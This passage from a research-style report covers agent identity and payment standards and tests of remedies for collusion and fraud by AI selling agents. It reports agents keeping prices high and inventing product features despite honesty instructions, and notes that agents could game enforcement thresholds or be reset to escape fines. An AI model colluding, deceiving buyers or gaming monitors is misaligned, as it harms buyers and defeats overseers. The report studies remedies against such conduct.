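More complete records also reveal more about honest users. When an agent signs in through OpenID Connect, the company that confirms the user's identity, such as Google or Facebook, can learn which services the agent visits. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym. Another option is verifiable credentials, signed statements that users can hold themselves and show only in part. A buyer might prove that a payment is authorised without giving a name. But the older sign-in standards have better-tested tools for renewing and cancelling permissions, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

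AP2 also limits what each party sees. The price limit is in the payment mandate, so a seller that uses a separate payment processor needn't learn that the buyer would pay $200. This protects the buyer's bargaining position, but the seller can't tell that a $260 offer exceeds the specialist's authority until the payment fails. That may matter in deciding who is bound by the deal.

IDs also create risks. Businesses could use a long-lasting ID to follow an agent from site to site, as they do with cookies, and learn its user's tastes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. It does not settle when an ID should lead to a person's identity.

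One compromise is for the seller to see only a pseudonym while the agent's provider keeps the user's name and discloses it to the authorities when the law requires. This lets the authorities trace an act to the user, but a data breach or an overreaching government could expose everyone on the provider's list.

Every extra check also takes time, and a strict ID requirement would exclude people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials where the stakes are high, such as large payments, and would still let agents without IDs use services. That seems right for a $185 phone, because a signed spending limit protects the buyer without telling the seller who the buyer is. A full identity check would be hard to justify for every small purchase.

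### Deployed standards and drafts

| Standard or proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | In wide use for people and ordinary apps |
| Verifiable credentials | Published web standard, with less mature tools |
| IDs for each agent session | Research proposal from 2024 |
| Agent and delegation tokens | Research proposal from 2025 |
| AP2 version 0.2 | Published specification with sample code, still under development |
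| Delegation between agents in AP2 | Not yet specified |

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards. The donation was announced on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The FIDO Alliance says version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is away. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for online checkouts, also includes AP2 mandates as an extension, as described in UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. A published specification doesn't show how many shops use it or how often agents pay this way.

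The donation reduces Google's formal control, but large companies still lead the work. The FIDO Alliance lists members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI as the first chairs of its group on agent sign-in, and members from Mastercard and Visa as chairs of its payments group. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google stay embedded in the field.

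A shared standard is probably still better for small firms than the expense of supporting a separate system for each large retailer. But it doesn't guarantee them access. AP2 lets sellers and payment companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of credentials that users hold themselves. Those that do could turn away a small provider's agents because the provider isn't on the list, even if it follows the specification exactly.

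## Tests of remedies for collusion and fraud

Good records help settle a dispute after a purchase has failed. Other remedies try to stop sellers' agents from overcharging or cheating. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) examine how each of the methods that authorities use against human cartels might work on software.

### Five remedies from human markets

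| Remedy | Example with people | Version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Deduct a penalty from the agent's profit, restrict its tools or exclude it |
| Leniency | MAN reported the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Spare the first agent that reports or abandons the scheme |
| Monitoring | Authorities screen bids for suspicious patterns | Log prices and messages, and have separate software search them |
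| Market design | Container lines stopped announcing non-binding future prices | Use sealed bids, hide or delay rivals' prices, bring in new sellers |
| Governance | Bidders certify that they chose their bids independently | Document each agent's design, let outsiders test it and keep a way to shut it down |

Sanctions and leniency work only if cartel members expect to lose something. Monitoring makes that loss more likely. Market design can work even on sellers that expect no penalty, because it makes high prices harder to sustain. Governance depends only partly on the expectation of a penalty, since a false certificate can lead to prosecution but an outside test can find a problem whether or not anyone fears being punished.

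Punishment may not deter agents as it deters people. An agent responds to a fine only if the fine affects something it was told or trained to pursue. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can copy or reset a penalised agent at almost no cost and release it under a new name. It is also hard to trace a high price to one agent or one part of its training. An agent may also have learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion, in which case it could not confess to colluding.

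These problems are smaller if the penalty falls on the agent's owner. A firm can't escape a fine by renaming its software, and its managers can change the agent's instructions. But an authority first has to identify the firm and show that it broke the law, which is difficult if the agent only watched public prices.

Idowu and colleagues describe a form of leniency, proposed by Banerjee, that needs no confession. It guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays out only if rivals retaliate. In theory, sellers then race to cut first and the guarantee never costs anything. It might have helped in Tran and Yu's cheater-trained pair, where a seller that cut its price by 10% lost money, but it would not have helped in their tit-for-tat pair, where a price cut was already profitable and neither agent tried one. Sellers might also take turns cutting prices and retaliating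 to collect the guarantee.

The mapping is conceptual, but it cites a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms. A program lost reward when its price exceeded the market average, and a large enough penalty brought collusion close to zero. As described, the penalty would not apply to two platforms that already charged the same high price, so it may work mainly by stopping either one from raising its price first.

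### Fines in a market where sellers choose quantities

*Institutional AI* compares a written ban on collusion with rules that a separate program enforces. It uses Lin and colleagues' two-product market, where each seller has a cost advantage in one product. This is a Cournot market, meaning sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

With the values that the paper reports for the original market, each product's price is

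price = 100 − total output ÷ 2

Two sellers can each make two products. Each product costs one seller $40 a unit to make and the other $50, and each seller has the lower cost for one of them. If each seller chooses the quantities that are best for it alone, the lower-cost seller of each product makes about 47 units, the other makes about 27, and the price is $63.33. Each seller then earns $1,444 a round across both products. If they divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each seller earns $1,800 a round, which is $356 more.

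A penalty removes this temptation if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. On a profit of $1,800, the fine would be $630, which would deter a seller that expected to be fined at least 57% of the time. Repeated violations raised the rate to 75% and then 100%.

The enforcing program was ordinary software that applied fixed thresholds to the sellers' output. For example, it checked whether one seller dominated a product. It issued a warning first, then fines, and in some cases suspended a seller for several rounds. Sellers that went back to competing could earn credits against their fines. Each round, the agents read a notice that gave their current status and explained how to recover from a penalty.

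The experiment covered three models, each paired with itself and with the other two. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each set of rules. The collusion score measures how far the sellers specialised beyond the competitive level, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
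| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban changed little, and the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini sellers. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings. They relied more on frequent penalties than on the threat of penalties. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings.

Fines may not explain the whole improvement. The agents under enforced rules received a new notice every round, while those under the written ban received a fixed text. A test with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

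The score also doesn't measure what buyers pay. In the example above, suppose the cheaper seller of each product makes 40 units and the other makes 20. Total output is still 60 and the price is still $70, but this would score as mild collusion because the sellers share both products. The enforcing program monitored the same kind of specialisation as the score, so agents could in principle learn to avoid fines and score as less collusive without lowering prices. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might game its thresholds. The lower profits are consistent with more competition, but fines account for part of the decline.

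### Changing what a pricing agent earns

Garra tested three remedies in the market with two similar products. The first was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced the profit that each agent saw:

reported profit = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

For example, if an agent had accumulated $10 in overcharges and the chance of detection was 5%, its reported profit would be 50 cents lower. The chance of detection rose with the market price. The third remedy was a new seller that picked a random price near $1.47 each round.

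The table shows the results with the instructions that had produced the higher prices in the experiments of Fish and colleagues.

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Price index | Runs above competitive price (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.47 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Random new seller | $1.33 | $1.38 | −0.37 | 0 |

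The damages worked even though nobody had told the agents about them. Garra searched the agents' plans and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The damages made high prices less profitable, so the agents charged less. This suggests that agents don't need to know about a penalty for it to work, as long as it quickly affects the profit they see.

A court may award real damages years later, or never, and an agent that sees 100 rounds of history couldn't connect them to its prices. A firm could deduct the expected cost of damages from the profits it reports to its agent, but it has little reason to do so if its agent's conduct is legal.

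The new seller had the largest effect, partly because a third seller takes customers from the other two. The competitive price in the table accounts for the third seller, and the agents still charged less than that price. Garra doubts that a price below the competitive level is the right goal, since it may put too much pressure on sellers.

These results are exploratory because they come from one model, with only seven runs for each combination of remedy and instructions. When the instructions encouraged undercutting, prices averaged $1.40 without a remedy, $1.45 with the warning and $1.43 with damages. Those differences may be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that either remedy helps when prices are already low.

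### Reputation penalties when nobody can check the truth

False product descriptions can harm buyers even when prices are low. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had sellers' agents write listings for products from real catalogues. The agents saw some of each product's true features and could add others. Under pressure to win sales, they invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, depending on the model, even though they were instructed to be honest.

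A marketplace often can't check such claims, but it can count complaints. The paper proposes lowering a seller's reputation after each round by

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − tolerance)

The penalty is zero if the complaint rate is below the tolerance. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. For the same complaint rate, a seller with a reputation of 1 loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of 0. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint about that seller should count for more.

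A seller does better by being honest if lying would lose it more future sales, through a worse reputation, than it would gain now. This requires lies to generate enough complaints to trigger the reputation penalty.

Suppose a dealer sells 100 phones and misleads ten buyers about the battery. If 30% of misled buyers complain, that makes three complaints. If 5% of the 90 satisfied buyers complain by mistake, that adds 4.5 on average. The total is 7.5%. If the tolerance is also 7.5%, the dealer loses no reputation. In general, the share of buyers that a seller can mislead without a penalty is

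(tolerance − mistaken complaint rate) ÷ (share of misled buyers who complain − mistaken complaint rate)

which is 0.025 ÷ 0.25, or 10%, in this case. A perfectly calculating dealer would therefore still tell some lies. If only 7.5% of misled buyers complained, the dealer could mislead all 100 and never pay a penalty, because the complaints would look like ordinary mistakes.

In simulations with 30 sellers, the penalty protected buyers mainly by sending less business to sellers with bad reputations. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a simpler penalty with no tolerance. Agents told to stay just within the tolerance misjudged it, went over it and lost their reputations.

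But the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied. They lied much less when software also gave them a short note after each fall in reputation. The note told the agent to reconsider what might have caused the loss but did not mention honesty. When the agents kept the note in memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models and by 17 and 34 points for two commercial ones. A neutral note given at the same moments had almost no effect.

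The note has to be included in the seller's own agent, so a dishonest seller can leave it out. A dishonest seller can also skip the training that Karten and colleagues used to make sellers hold steadier prices. The penalty doesn't need the seller's cooperation, but rivals could abuse it. An honest dealer with 100 buyers and five mistaken complaints would exceed the tolerance if a rival sent three fake buyers to complain. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work.

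### Limiting what strangers can receive

A dishonest seller can also get praise from fake accounts at little cost. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose a payment system in which a fraudster can't receive more money by adding accounts. The system limits the total amount honest agents can have at risk with a group of dishonest ones at any moment, whereas signed permissions limit a single buyer's agent.

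Each agent sets a limit, called a capacity, on how far it trusts another. A payment goes through only if a path of trusted parties connects the buyer to the seller and every link on the path has enough capacity left. A large payment can also be split across several paths.

Suppose the buyer's assistant trusts the specialist for $300, and the specialist trusts a phone seller for $200. The assistant has no direct link to the seller. A payment of $185 ties up part of both links until the assistant reports how the purchase went.

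| Stage | Assistant to specialist | Specialist to seller | Assistant to seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $300 | $200 | – |
| While the purchase is open | $115 | $15 | – |
| After a good report | $300 | $200 | $185 |
| After a neutral report or none | $300 | $200 | – |
| After a bad report | $115 | $15 | – |

Now suppose the seller creates 10,000 accounts that all claim to trust each other for a million dollars. Before the payment, every path from the assistant to those accounts still crosses the $200 link, so the accounts can't receive more than a total of $200. If a market instead allowed payments of $200 to any account with good ratings, the seller could receive up to $2 million.

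The $185 moves to the seller immediately. Because these limits are not deposits, the buyer loses the money if no phone arrives. The specialist pays nothing, but other agents can send less money through it in future.

The system also limits losses at any one moment but not over time. A fraudster can deliver one phone honestly, gain the new $185 link and then cheat on a larger scale. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the capacity returns and the seller can cheat again. A malicious buyer can block honest trade by leaving purchases open or filing false complaints, although the system limits the damage from false complaints in proportion to what dishonest buyers have paid honest sellers.

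Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 fake accounts, and the amount at risk never exceeded the limit. This follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. A more informative test measured how many legitimate payments the system would accept. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments, none larger than about $12. Even with the most generous settings in that test, the system accepted only half of them. Most refusals occurred because the network had too few links or too little capacity. In large artificial networks with more links, the system accepted nearly all payments under the same settings.

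Processing a simple payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is small compared with the price of a $185 phone but about 4 to 21 times the price of a one-cent data request.

### Who would run the remedies

All these tests took place in simulations. AgentValve used real transaction data, but its software ran on a local test blockchain with no real money. In the simulated markets, the researchers could fine an agent or change its reputation at any time, but an open market has no single operator with that power.

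| Remedy | Who could run it | How a seller could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for dividing a market | A body that sees every seller's output and can collect money | Sell elsewhere or return under a new name |
| Expected damages | The seller's own firm | Leave the deduction out |
| New seller | Any firm with goods to sell | Hard to avoid unless buyers' agents ignore newcomers |
| Reputation penalty | A marketplace or shared registry | Open a new account or move to another site |
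| AgentValve | A program on a blockchain, once someone has chosen the first trusted parties | Ask for payment another way |

Idowu and colleagues warn that platforms with looser rules may attract more business, which could lead to a race to the bottom. This is most likely if buyers follow the sellers. A colluding seller gains little by moving to a market without customers, so a platform can keep a remedy in place if enough buyers' agents refuse to trade elsewhere. Buyers can more easily avoid markets with fraud, which they may notice, than markets with inflated prices that look normal.

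The remedies can also work against each other. Hiding or rotating sellers' identities makes it harder for colluding agents to recognise their partners, but reputation penalties work only if sellers keep the same identities. Publishing every price helps investigators but also helps a cartel detect undercutting.

Remedies for collusion and fraud conflict most seriously over the entry of new sellers. Entry lowered prices most in Garra's tests, but protection against fraud can discourage it. Under AgentValve, a new seller can get its first $50 of capacity by paying a nonrefundable $50 fee. This makes fake accounts expensive, but an honest new seller pays the same fee before it has sold anything.
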